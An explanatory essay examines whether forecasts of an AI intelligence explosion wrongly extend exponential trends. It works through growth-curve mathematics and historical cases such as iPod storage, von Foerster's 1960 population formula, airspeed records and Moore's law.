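# Exponentialism: do forecasts of runaway AI mistake S-curves for exponentials?

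## What the charge says and how the growth curves differ

Exponentialism is the mistake of assuming that something that has been growing exponentially will keep doing so. The name comes from the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017), who listed it fifth among seven errors people make when predicting the future of artificial intelligence (AI). Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per unit of time, so the doubling time stays the same. Many things that start out growing this way later slow down and level off at a ceiling, tracing an S-curve. Critics make the charge of exponentialism mainly against forecasts of an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems building better AI systems. They think the forecasters have extended a short run of fast growth past the point where it has to level off.

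Brooks's best example is one of his own forecasts. In the early 2000s, when he had to help raise money for more than 90 research groups, he liked to show sponsors how much storage about $400 would buy in an iPod, Apple's portable music player. The amount doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 20 in 2004, 40 in 2005, 80 in 2006 and 160 in 2007. Ten more doublings would have put about 160,000 gigabytes in a $400 iPod by 2017. When Brooks wrote his essay that year, the top iPod had 128 gigabytes, less than the 2007 model, and the top iPhone had 256 and cost more than $400. The extrapolation was about 1,250 times too high for the iPod and more than 600 times too high for the iPhone.

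Brooks had published a bolder version of this extrapolation in November 2004, in his MIT Technology Review column *The Other Exponentials*. With only two of the five data points available, he wrote that if storage kept doubling every year, people would be carrying 20 petabytes (20 million gigabytes) in their pockets within 20 years. This didn't happen, and in 2017 he explained that customers had stopped asking for more storage once their music fitted. The 2004 column had already noted that an iPod could hold the average listener's entire music collection, yet storage doubled three more times before the doubling stopped. The column also underestimated how far the cost of sequencing a human genome would fall. Brooks expected it to reach $32,000 by 2020, but by then laboratories were doing it for about $1,000.

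Brooks's 2017 essay lists three ways in which an exponential trend can fail. The process can hit a physical limit, demand can run out (as it did for iPod storage and must for a social network once everyone has joined), or the growth may never have been exponential. His example of a physical limit is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip, at first every year and later about every two. It lasted for fifty years because a chip only has to register whether a charge is present, so engineers could keep halving the number of electrons until so few were left that quantum effects took over.

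Brooks counted AI among the trends that were never exponential. Deep learning, the method behind the current boom, had taken thirty years to develop, and nobody had predicted its success. He saw it as an isolated event, with no process like the halving of charge to produce further advances at a steady rate. This part of the essay has aged worst, because several measures of AI capability have since doubled on a fairly regular schedule for years, although nobody understands the mechanism behind them as well as engineers understood the one behind Moore's law.

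### Good's argument, and where the charge applies

The idea of an intelligence explosion is much older than any of these measurements. The British mathematician I. J. Good set it out in 1965 in a paper called *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The central paragraph, which appears among organism.earth's quotations from Irving John Good, comes apart into four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
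2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.

These steps include no trend line, so as they stand they can't be faulted for extending one too far. The charge applies in two places. The first is before step 1, where forecasters have to say when such a machine will exist, or whether it will exist at all, and usually answer by extending a trend. The second is between steps 3 and 4, where a single improvement turns into a long run of them.

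That passage needs an extra assumption, because step 3 could hold true forever without any explosion. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 50% better by some measure, the successor designs one that is 25% better, the next manages 12.5%, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, but none ever gets beyond about 2.4 times the starting level. If each generation instead improves on the last by a steady 50%, ten generations multiply the starting level by 58. Whether there is an explosion depends on how the gains change from one round to the next. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known proponents of the argument, treats it this way in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which examines the growth rate of "cognitive reinvestment", or how much additional ability a system gains by using its existing ability to improve itself. A proponent who argues like this isn't committing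 Brooks's error, but needs to give some evidence about those gains.

### Smil and Modis

Two other writers make the charge on grounds that aren't specific to AI. Vaclav Smil, who writes on energy and the history of technology, complained in *Moore's Curse* (IEEE Spectrum, 2015) that the success of computer chips had spoiled people's sense of how fast technology improves. Most of the technologies that keep people fed, housed and moving improve by 1.5 to 3% a year. American corn yields have risen by about 2% a year since 1950, the fuel efficiency of new American cars rose by 2.5% a year between 1973 and 2014, and the energy needed to make a ton of steel fell by about 1.7% a year between 1950 and 2010. Growth of 2% a year is also exponential, doubling every 35 years, so Smil's point here is that people have mistaken the fastest exponential growth in industrial history for a typical rate.

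Smil firmly believes that such growth ends. In *Growth and civilisation*, Diane Coyle sums up the theme of his 2019 book *Growth*: physics sets limits, so almost everything follows an S-curve, though predicting where the curve will turn is harder. Smil doesn't offer to predict the turn, and in a New Yorker profile excerpted by Hely (2024) he calls forecasting "a pathetically and inexorably ever-failing endeavor". This is slightly at odds with Smil (2023), *Tech Progress Is Slowing Down*, where he writes that rapid exponential growth in computing "will soon become history", as it did for every earlier technology.

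Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecasting consultant, is far more willing to give numbers. He criticizes Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* collected dozens of exponential trends and extended them to a rupture in human history around 2045. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) replies under the heading "There are No Exponentials. There are Only S-Curves". According to Modis, Kurzweil concedes that the exponentials will eventually bend, but holds that they will do so only after the Singularity, too late to matter. They therefore disagree about when the trends will bend and at what level, and we need the equations to tell whether an S-curve can predict either.

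### Four kinds of growth

In the table, A is the growing quantity, A₀ is its starting value, t is time, and dA/dt is A's growth rate at time t. The letters c and k stand for constants, K is the ceiling, and t₀ is the time when a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling.

| Curve | Rule in words | Equation | Solution | Doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | The same amount comes on top in every period | dA/dt = c | A = A₀ + ct | Each is twice as long as the last |
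| Exponential | Growth is proportional to the amount already there | dA/dt = kA | A = A₀e^(kt) | Constant, at 0.69/k |
| Logistic | Growth is proportional to the amount already there and to the share of the ceiling still unfilled | dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K) | A = K / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))) | Nearly constant at first, then longer and longer |
| Hyperbolic | Growth is proportional to the square of the amount already there | dA/dt = kA² | A = A₀ / (1 − kA₀t) | Each is half as long as the last |

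The logistic curve is the simplest S-curve. Biologists use it to model populations such as rabbits in a fenced field. The population grows slowly at first because there are few parents, and slowly again near its ceiling because little grass is left. It grows fastest at the inflection point, which on a logistic curve falls at exactly half the ceiling.

Unlike the other curves, hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a finite date. If the first doubling takes a year, the second six months, the third three months, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. Nothing physical can do this, so the equation must stop describing the world by that date. Hyperbolic growth is one kind of superexponential growth, meaning growth whose percentage rate rises, and it appears in some equations for AI that improves AI. A forecast based on those equations is a stronger claim than one that extends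 a constant doubling time.

### Why early data say so little about the ceiling

Dividing the logistic equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, k(1 − A/K). At the start this is almost k, the same as for an exponential. The rate is still 99% of its starting value when A reaches 1% of the ceiling, 90% at 10% of the ceiling, and 50% at half the ceiling.

Suppose a series starts at a thousandth of its ceiling and at first doubles every year. It reaches 1% of the ceiling after a little over three years, when its doubling time is four days longer than at the start. It reaches 10% after just under seven years, when the doubling time is about forty days longer than at the start. Few real measurements are clean enough to show a change of that size. But only 3.2 years later, the series reaches half its ceiling and can never double again. Someone who saw steady exponential growth in the first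 seven years would have read the data correctly but had almost no warning of the slowdown.

In Modis's example of cumulative oil production in the United States, an exponential fits the data from 1859 to 1951 about as well as a logistic curve does. The two curves separate only after that, at around 20% of the ceiling. Modis also fits world population twice. Twentieth-century data give a curve that is already flattening, while data since the time of Christ, in fifty-year steps, give a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people around the year 2700. He acknowledges an error of up to 75% in either direction on that figure, which looks too small given the other fit.

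Modis nevertheless tries to derive a limit from the curve. By the time a logistic has reached 13% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is 15% above it, and he judges that nobody could confuse the two from then on. A process that still looks exponential must therefore have at least a roughly sevenfold increase ahead of it. This lower limit follows from the equation, but the upper limit requires a further idea, that a process can't have a serious impact on society until it has completed a tenth of its growth, just as a seedling below a tenth of the tree's final height can still be eaten by rabbits. Kurzweil's trends are supposed to be at the "knee" now, the point where they start to matter. In the three cases he examines (oil, chips and population), Modis places the knee at between 7 and 13% of the ceiling. On these figures, at most a 14-fold increase remains, which is too little for a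 Singularity.

The case of the chips doesn't support this. Modis based the ceiling on Gordon Moore's expectation of three more generations. That means at most three more doublings, or a factor of eight, so placing the knee at an eighth of the ceiling, or 12.5%, followed from the assumed ceiling. The tenth-of-the-ceiling rule also does badly. According to Smil (2022), in *Explosive Power Beats Even Moore’s Law*, Intel's 1993 Pentium had 3.1 million transistors, and the largest count had since passed 50 billion. Personal computers were plainly changing offices in 1993, when transistor counts were less than 0.01% of a level they later reached.

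Modis's forecasts have a mixed record. He fitted an S-curve to American AIDS deaths up to 1988 and forecast that they would level off at 2.3% of all deaths, when others feared far worse. Later data supported his forecast. For chips, the newest processor in his 2012 chart had about 3 billion transistors, so the eightfold increase he predicted would have ended near 25 billion. Smil reports a chip with 50 billion, twice that number, though it was made by Apple and Modis had tracked Intel's chips. Modis also thought that internet use had reached its ceiling in the United States, at 72% of the population, and that outside America and Europe it would stall at 33% for some time. More than 90% of Americans and well over half of the world's people are now online. He was right that all these curves would bend, but he put the bend too low for chips and the internet.

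### What a higher ceiling buys

The same arithmetic weakens one reply to the critics, that the ceiling is very far away. Raising the ceiling a thousandfold allows only about ten more doublings, since ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024. Those ten doublings would take 350 years for corn yields, twenty years for transistors at one doubling every two years, and only three years for a measure of AI ability that doubled every 3.6 months.

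When growth is this fast, even a huge disagreement about the ceiling implies only a modest one about when growth stops accelerating. A critic and a forecaster whose estimates of how far AI can go differ by a factor of a thousand may disagree by only three years about when that happens. This shouldn't reassure either of them much, because a great deal could happen in three years.

### Three questions in one slogan

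The charge is usually shortened to the claim that all exponentials eventually turn into S-curves. This conflates three questions with different answers: whether growth ends, when it ends, and whether it ends below human ability or far above it.

Almost everyone, including Kurzweil, agrees that growth ends, so an argument that shows only this doesn't refute anyone. Scott Alexander agrees too in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, and objects only that pointing this out doesn't establish when growth will end.

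The shape of the curve is little help in predicting when it will bend until the bend is well under way. One has to know what drives the growth and what could run out, such as electrons, customers or money. Even this may not be enough. With the iPod, Brooks knew about the full music collection and still couldn't have named 2007 as the date.

The level at which growth stops, relative to human ability, matters most for an intelligence explosion, but critics tend to discuss it least. Suppose an important threshold, such as matching the best human researchers, is 100 times the present level on whatever scale is in use. If the ceiling is only 10 times the present level, AI never reaches the threshold. If the ceiling is 1,000 times the present level, AI reaches the threshold at a tenth of the ceiling, when its growth rate is still 90% of the original. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a pure exponential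 would take about two years to reach the threshold, and this S-curve would take about 16 days longer.

To rule out an explosion by pointing to a ceiling, a critic therefore has to argue that the ceiling is low, not just that one exists. Brooks doesn't argue this. He thinks human-level AI is possible in principle but much further off than most people suppose. One might argue that AI systems learn mainly from what people have written and so should level off near what people know. That is a real argument about a mechanism, and it may hold in some fields, but it didn't in chess and Go, where programs passed the human champions and kept improving.

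In his 2004 column, Brooks predicted that compact discs would stop being a practical way to distribute music and that the drives for reading them would disappear from personal computers. Both things happened, although the growth in iPod storage that he was extrapolating stopped 17 years short of his target date. Neither change required anything close to 20 petabytes of storage.

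## World population and the 1960 forecast of infinite growth in 2026

In November 1960 the journal *Science* published a forecast that the world's population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. When that day came, about 8.3 billion people were alive. The forecast came from a hyperbola that matched nearly two thousand years of population estimates, a far longer record than exists for any measure of AI. Actual growth fell below what the curve predicted without coming near any physical limit.

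### The formula and how seriously its authors meant it

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, started from the usual equation for a population, *dN/dt = aN*, where *N* is the number of individuals and *a* is births minus deaths per individual per year. On a logistic curve, *a* falls as crowding increases. Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois who studied self-regulating systems, thought people might be different because they communicate. A species that can form coalitions comes to act together against nature, and each additional member may then make life easier for the rest. *Doomsday* therefore makes *a* increase with *N*, as *a = a₀N^(1/k)*. With *k* close to 1, growth is roughly proportional to the square of the population.

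They then collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, from encyclopedias, almanacs and official yearbooks, leaving out any that seemed to copy one another. The best fit was:

population = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The typical error was about 7%. On this formula each doubling takes about half the time remaining until the end date, so 34 years in 1960 and five years by late 2016. (The paper prints 0.445 of the remaining time, but its own equation gives 0.50.)

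"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" says that Charlemagne, with the evidence of his day, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. By 1960 the forecast required extrapolating only 4% beyond the last data point. That percentage is measured in calendar years from the birth of Christ, and the extrapolation looks much less safe when measured in doublings. Under the paper's formula, population doubled a little under five times between year 0 and 1958. It then had to double another six times by the start of 2026, and infinitely many times in the ten and a half months after that.

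Von Foerster and his coauthors don't seem to have believed in the date. Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who calls it a joke because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and the fit had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. They also ran the formula backward for fun, which put the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. Luis Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, recalls in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that it was a tongue-in-cheek way of saying people should act to limit population growth before finite resources limited it.

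The end of the paper supports Rocha's account. It proposes a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism for holding the population steady, which would mean halving the birth rate and reducing the average family to just over two children. The authors expected this to be extraordinarily difficult. They mention taxes on large families and one-way emigration into space. Cohen's complaint that von Foerster didn't allow for people choosing to have fewer children is therefore a fair criticism of the equation but not quite of the paper. The global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960, according to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*.

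### When the curve and the population parted

The table compares the formula's results with figures from the United Nations (UN) 2024 revision, as given in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026). Population totals are for 1 January. The formula's growth rate is the instantaneous rate on that date, while the actual rate covers the whole year.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth rate in the formula | Actual growth rate |
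|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 2.99 | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| 1975 | 3.59 | 4.03 | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| 1994 | 5.64 | 5.63 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.13 | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.85 | 14% | 0.9% |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.27 | 114% | 0.8% |

The UN projects a world population of 8.30 billion on 1 July 2026. The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives 8.2 billion for the same month.

The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation stayed fairly accurate until about 1993. He is right about the totals, since the forecast population passed the actual one almost exactly at the start of 1994. But by then the formula's growth rate was already twice the real one. The totals agreed only because the population had risen above the forecast in the 1960s and 1970s, and the forecast took until then to catch up. The growth rates had diverged around 1975, nearly twenty years earlier.

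Even the growth rates would have been hard to interpret at the time. Growth peaked at 2.28% in 1963, three years after the paper came out, but part of that peak was a rebound from China's famine of 1959 to 1961. The rate stayed near 2% until the early 1970s, fell to about 1.75% in 1977, then rose to 1.84% in 1987. Someone looking at the figures that year could reasonably have thought the decline was over.

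With hindsight, the turn looks a lot like the middle of an S-curve. The yearly increase was largest in 1990, at about 94 million people, when the population was 5.3 billion. That is 52% of the 10.29 billion peak the UN projects for 2084, very close to the 50% at which a logistic curve grows fastest. The resemblance probably won't last, because the UN expects the population to shrink after the peak instead of leveling off.

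### Why the curve fitted for so long

The 1960 paper doesn't explain in any detail how cooperation makes a population grow faster. Hart (2026), in *News just in*, puts the basic idea simply: people have an advantage over bacteria in a dish, because they can think. The economist Michael Kremer turned this into a model in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). In its simplest form it has four steps:

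1. People produce output on a fixed amount of land. Output is Y = AP^α, where A is the level of technology, P is the population, and α lies between 0 and 1, so each extra worker adds less than the one before.
2. Population grows until income per person is back at subsistence level, y. This gives P = (A/y)^(1/(1−α)). If α is 0.5, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 2% more people, who are no richer than their parents.
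3. Each person has the same small chance, g, of inventing something useful, and everyone else can then use the invention too. Technology therefore grows at the rate gP.
4. Putting these together, population grows at the rate gP/(1−α). The growth rate is proportional to the number of people, as in von Foerster's formula.

In the model, more people have more ideas, the ideas increase food production, and the extra food supports more people. This depends heavily on people being able to share ideas. A better plow has to be invented only once, however many farmers there are, so a larger population benefits more from each invention and also produces more inventions.

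Kremer tested the model against population estimates from one million BC to 1990 and found that the growth rate had risen roughly in proportion to the population for most of that time, but not in recent decades. He also used a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice sheets raised the seas, which separated the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island from the Old World and from each other. If more people means more ideas, the larger regions should have been more advanced when Europeans reconnected them after 1500, and they were. The Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas with their cities and farming, then Australia, and then Tasmania, where people had no boomerangs or spear-throwers. On Flinders Island, the smallest region, the people had died out.

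This is neat evidence, but it covers only five regions, and they also differed in other ways. For example, the Old World had many more large animals suitable for domestication, which Jared Diamond later used to explain much of the same ranking. A bigger landmass would tend to have both more people and more useful species, and five regions are too few to separate their effects.

### What broke the loop

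In the second step of Kremer's simple model, people turn any extra output into more surviving children until they are as poor as before. This stopped being true during the last two centuries. As countries grew richer, death rates fell and then birth rates fell too, a change called the demographic transition. Parents who expected their children to survive had fewer of them and spent more on each. Women with schooling and wages gave up more by having another child, and contraception became better and cheaper. Turner (2025), in *The Case for Gradual Population Decline*, ties low fertility to prosperity and women's education, and describes the pattern as consistent over the past half-century. Kremer accounted for this change in a fuller version of his model, in which population growth rises with income in poor societies and falls with it in rich ones.

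The doubling times show the change. According to Our World in Data, world population took nearly seven centuries to grow from 0.25 to 0.5 billion, a level it reached in the middle of the 16th century. It took about 250 more years to reach one billion. Global Issues' *Planet Earth's Increasing Population of 8 Billion* (2026) gives 123 years for the doubling to two billion and 47 for the doubling to four billion, which ended in 1974. The doubling to eight billion took 48 years, whereas on a hyperbola it would have taken about half as long as the previous one.

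Population growth did not slow because of a physical limit. Von Foerster and his co-authors correctly predicted that technology would keep food production in step with population, but they expected people to be "squeezed to death" instead of starving. Space has not run out either, since 8.3 billion people on the land area used in the paper comes to about 158 per square mile, roughly half the density of France.

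The slowdown in population growth was foreseeable to a fair extent in 1960. French birth rates had been falling since the late 18th century, and demographers had described the demographic transition in general terms by the 1940s. A 1958 UN projection, which used assumptions about births and deaths instead of fitting a curve to population totals, gave about 6.3 billion for the year 2000, much closer to the actual figure than the formula's 6.88 billion. But the United States and several other rich countries were in the middle of a baby boom that transition theory hadn't predicted, and nobody knew when fertility would fall in Asia and Latin America.

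There was also a biological limit that was easy to calculate. Births alone can't make a human population grow much faster than about 4% a year, a rate that Kenya came close to around 1980. The formula's growth rate passes 4% in 2002, so the formula had to fail by about then even if every woman on Earth had wanted as many children as possible. A critic who relied on this argument in 1960 would have been right that the formula would fail, but would have expected the break more than 25 years too late, because people's choices stopped the acceleration well before the limit.

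Forecasts of the peak have kept falling since. *Growing or shrinking?* (Foxen, 2024) reports that the UN now expects 10.2 billion people in 2100, 700 million fewer than it expected a decade earlier. Some researchers think even this is too high. *新研究* (Red Star News, 红星新闻, 2026) describes an August 2026 paper in which the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimate that world fertility may already have dropped below the level needed to replace each generation. In their model, the population peaks at 9 billion in 2056. If they are right, the human part of Kremer's loop will soon reverse, with fewer people each year to have ideas.

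### Could AI workers restore it?

This is close to an ideal example for critics of AI forecasts. A superexponential curve fitted the data for centuries and had a sensible mechanism behind it, but it still failed. However, the mechanism also shows which step failed. People still have ideas, and ideas still raise output, but extra output no longer leads to extra people. AI might be able to replace that step.

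Scott Alexander argued in his essay *1960* (Alexander 2019) that the slowdown in population growth cancelled the singularity that von Foerster's equation had predicted, and that AI might bring it back by turning money into researchers. Tom Davidson developed the idea at length in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He defines explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30% a year, around ten times the usual rate today. His loop is Kremer's with AI systems in place of people. More output pays for more AI systems, which produce more ideas, which raise output. This loop doesn't depend on people choosing to have children, because a company that earns more by running more AI workers has an incentive to buy more chips. Starting another copy of a trained model also takes minutes, whereas raising and educating a person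 takes about twenty years.

I think of the strength of this reply as depending on how complete the substitution is.

Extra output turns into extra labor if AI systems can do almost every job, including the research, but any necessary tasks that still need people hold back the rest. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, argues that when an economy automates most tasks, its growth comes to depend on the essential ones that are hard to improve. A thousand times as many AI chemists would be of limited use if each experiment still took a month and needed a human technician.

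The AI feedback loop also depends on people's decisions, as population growth did. Investors have to keep putting the proceeds into chips and power stations, and governments have to let them. Unlike a family that has two children instead of six, a company that stops investing may well lose out to its rivals. Still, very few people in 1960 expected prosperity to make families smaller almost everywhere, which is some reason to be wary of assuming that people will keep reinvesting at the same rate once they are much richer.

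Another objection is that the early population figures are largely guesses, because nobody counted the world's population before modern times. Von Foerster's formula gives about 95 million people for year 0, while Kremer used 170 million for the year 1. The formula gives about 160 million for the early ninth century, compared with 250 million from Our World in Data. The 7% error in the 1960 paper therefore measures how well the curve matched the particular estimates the paper used, and is much weaker evidence of how well it matched the actual population.

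Ben Garfinkel made this objection in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), arguing that the data from before modern times are too poor to distinguish a smooth hyperbola from a few long periods of roughly steady growth with jumps between them, such as the coming of farming and the Industrial Revolution. If growth came in jumps, there may never have been a single feedback loop running through all of history for AI to restore. The acceleration between about 1800 and the 1960s is much better documented, but part of it came from falling death rates, which can't fall forever.

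Davidson's argument depends partly on standard models of economic growth, which also produce acceleration when output can buy more labor. Without the ancient figures, it would depend mostly on those models and on whether AI can substitute for people, which two thousand years of population estimates can't settle.

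## Aircraft speed and computer chips: growth through successive technologies

World population grew through a single feedback loop, and nothing replaced that loop when people began to have smaller families. In technology, a new method can take over from an old one. Jets arrived just as propeller aircraft were nearing their limits, and computers moved from vacuum tubes to separate transistors and then to chips. If a new method always arrives when the old one reaches its limits, growth can continue after each method's S-curve levels off. Aircraft speed and computing both grew this way for decades, but only computing has continued to do so.

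### Seventy years of airspeed records

The official speed record for crewed aircraft that take off and land under their own power rose from 41 km/h in 1906 to 3,530 km/h in 1976. Nobody has broken it in the fifty years since.

| Period | Engine | Record at start and end (km/h) | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906–1913 | Propeller | 41 to 204 | 3 years |
| 1913–1939 | Propeller | 204 to 755 | 13.5 years |
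| 1939–1945 | Change from propeller to jet | 755 to 976 | 18 years |
| 1945–1965 | Jet | 976 to 3,332 | 11 years |
| 1965–1976 | Jet | 3,332 to 3,530 | 135 years |
| 1976–2026 | Jet | 3,530 | No growth |

Propellers limit an aircraft's speed because the tips of the blades move faster than the aircraft does. As the tips approach the speed of sound, their drag rises steeply and they produce less thrust. Between September 1931 and April 1939, the speed record for propeller aircraft rose by only 15%. The first jet aircraft, the German Heinkel He 178, flew four months later.

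A chain of technologies produces exponential growth only if each one multiplies performance by about as much as the one before, in about the same time. In aircraft, propellers multiplied the speed record by 18 in 32 years, but jets multiplied it by only 4.7 in the next 37. Growth was therefore slowing from one generation to the next well before it stopped. Someone who looked only at jets in 1965 would have missed this, because jets had been doubling the record every 11 years for two decades. If that rate had continued to the present, the record would now be about 160,000 km/h, four times the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity.

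### Why the 1976 record still stands

The SR-71 Blackbird, the American spy plane that holds the record, was already an old design in 1976. According to *Design and Development of the Blackbird* (Merlin, 2009), Lockheed's chief engineer made the first sketch in April 1958, and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) chose the final version of the SR-71's predecessor, the A-12, in 1959. The aircraft that set the 1965 record came from the same family. The designs behind the last real advance in the speed of crewed jets therefore date from before 1960, so the dates of the records make the growth seem to have lasted longer than it did.

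Heat was the main engineering problem. A fast aircraft heats the air it pushes ahead of it, and the temperature rise grows roughly with the square of the speed. In the thin, cold air where the Blackbird flew, the rise is about 110 °C at 1.6 times the speed of sound (Mach 1.6), 440 °C at Mach 3.2 and 1,800 °C at Mach 6.4. The Blackbird performed best at Mach 3.2, where its skin averaged about 240 to 330 °C and some parts reached 565 °C. That was too hot for aluminum, so Lockheed made 93% of the structure from titanium alloys.

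Titanium was hard to work with. Merlin reports that Lockheed could at first cut the strongest alloys at only 5% of the rate for aluminum, and that a drill bit lasted 17 holes on the first A-12. Cadmium from ordinary plated hand tools could corrode the metal. The aircraft also needed a special fuel so hard to light that a burning match would go out in a puddle of it. Ground crews had to tolerate leaking fuel tanks because the structure needed room to expand in flight.

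None of this shows that 3,530 km/h is a ceiling. The X-15, a piloted rocket plane launched from a bomber, reached 7,274 km/h in 1967. NASA's uncrewed X-43A reached 10,870 km/h in 2004 with a scramjet, an engine that burns fuel in air moving through it at supersonic speed. *Double digits! Air-launched 'Talon A' hypersonic vehicle notches big flight milestone* (Wall, 2026) reports that Stratolaunch has made more than ten flights of its Talon-A, an uncrewed vehicle that can reach five times the speed of sound. None of these flights counts under the rules for the SR-71's record.

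Few customers wanted a faster aircraft that did fit the rules. During the competition that led to the A-12, Lockheed's rival Convair offered the CIA a ramjet aircraft that would be dropped from a supersonic bomber and fly at Mach 4.25, but then abandoned it as impractical. (A ramjet has no compressor and uses its forward speed to compress the incoming air.) The CIA accepted a lower cruising altitude in return for an aircraft that was harder to detect by radar. Later, the Pentagon cancelled the interceptor version of the A-12 to save money. The Air Force retired the SR-71 in 1990, revived a few in 1995 and retired them again in 1997. Satellites could do much of the same work without risking a pilot.

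Airlines had even less reason to go faster. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it burned a lot of fuel per seat, and the United States had banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973. Ordinary airliners still cruise at about 900 km/h. New high-speed aircraft are now largely trying to match speeds reached decades ago. *High-Speed Aircraft Startup Hermeus Joins Forces With Northrop Grumman* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an uncrewed Hermeus jet that first broke the sound barrier in May 2026 and a successor that the company hopes to push beyond Mach 2.

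In the Astral Codex Ten essay, Scott Alexander uses airspeed as an example of a bend that experts could have predicted. He argues that a smart engineer could have worked out that ramjets reach their limit at about 3,500 km/h, and a smart economist that no country had a good enough reason to pay for the next step. The engineering claim is wrong, because Lockheed's uncrewed X-7 had passed Mach 4 on a ramjet in the 1950s. The economic claim is right in hindsight but would have been a risky forecast at the time. In the late 1960s the American government was paying Boeing to develop a Mach 2.7 airliner, and Congress didn't cut the funding until 1971.

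### Several trends under the name of Moore's law

Gordon Moore's original observation in 1965 was about the number of components per chip that made each component cheapest. People have since used "Moore's law" for the number of transistors on a chip, the number per square millimeter, clock speed and the amount of computing a dollar buys. These quantities rose together for so long that it hardly mattered which one people meant, but it matters a lot now that they no longer rise together.

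| Quantity | Earlier chip | Later chip | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 2,300 (Intel 4004, 1971) | 80 billion (Nvidia H100, 2022) | 2.0 years |
| Transistors per square millimeter | 190 (Intel 4004, 1971) | 98 million (Nvidia H100, 2022) | 2.7 years |
| Clock speed to 2004 | 0.00074 gigahertz (Intel 4004, 1971) | 3.8 gigahertz (Intel Pentium 4, 2004) | 2.7 years |
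| Clock speed since 2004 | 3.8 gigahertz (Intel Pentium 4, 2004) | 6.2 gigahertz (Intel Core i9, 2024) | 28 years |
| 16-bit operations per second on an AI chip | 21 trillion (Nvidia P100, 2016) | About 2,250 trillion (Nvidia B200, 2024) | 1.2 years |

The first two rows compare the same pair of chips but show different amounts of growth. The transistor count doubled 25 times in 51 years, which matches the usual statement of Moore's law, but only 19 of those doublings came from packing transistors more tightly. The other six came from enlarging the chip from 12 square millimeters to 814. Manufacturers can't repeat this increase, because 814 square millimeters is close to the largest area their printing machines can expose at once.

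Nvidia has got around that limit by joining two large pieces of silicon in one package and selling them as one chip. Its Rubin chip, presented in January 2026, has 336 billion transistors, 4.2 times as many as the H100 had four years earlier. That is almost exactly a doubling every two years. But each piece of silicon holds at most about 2.1 times as many transistors as the H100, so the number per piece now takes nearly four years to double. Density is still rising, and estimates for the densest logic from TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, are around 300 million transistors per square millimeter.

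The performance of AI chips has grown much faster than their transistor counts. Between the P100 and the B200, the number of transistors rose about 14-fold and the number of 16-bit operations per second about 100-fold. Most of the extra gain came from circuits that only multiply blocks of numbers, which is most of the work in a neural network. The B200 also draws about three times as much power. Chipmakers also commonly increase the number of operations per second by using less precise numbers. Nvidia's headline figure for Rubin, 50,000 trillion operations per second, is for 4-bit numbers, which can be halved in length only twice more before reaching a single bit.

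### Why clocks stopped getting faster

For most of this history, a smaller transistor was also a faster one that used less power. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues worked out the rules in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974). The power that a transistor uses as it switches is roughly

P = CV²f,

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to switch it), V is the voltage and f is the number of switches per second. Suppose engineers make every dimension 1.4 times smaller and lower the voltage by the same factor. C and V each fall by a factor of 1.4, while f can rise by 1.4, so P falls by 1.4², or about half. Twice as many transistors now fit into the same area. The chip therefore has twice the transistors, runs 1.4 times as fast and uses no more power than before. This is Dennard scaling.

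It depends on the voltage falling every time. A transistor is a switch that turns on above a threshold voltage, and the chip's supply voltage has to stay well above that threshold. Engineers can lower both, but some current leaks through even when the switch is off, and this leak grows exponentially as the threshold falls. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues explained in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (2005) that the leak depends on the thermal energy of the electrons, which doesn't shrink with the transistor. Their figures imply that lowering the threshold by about 80 millivolts increases the leak tenfold.

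The voltage stopped falling at around one volt. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) describes a second limit, the insulating layer inside each transistor, which leaked current badly once it was less than seven atoms thick. In 2007 manufacturers switched to a hafnium-based insulator, which helped them keep shrinking transistors but didn't make the voltage fall as it had before.

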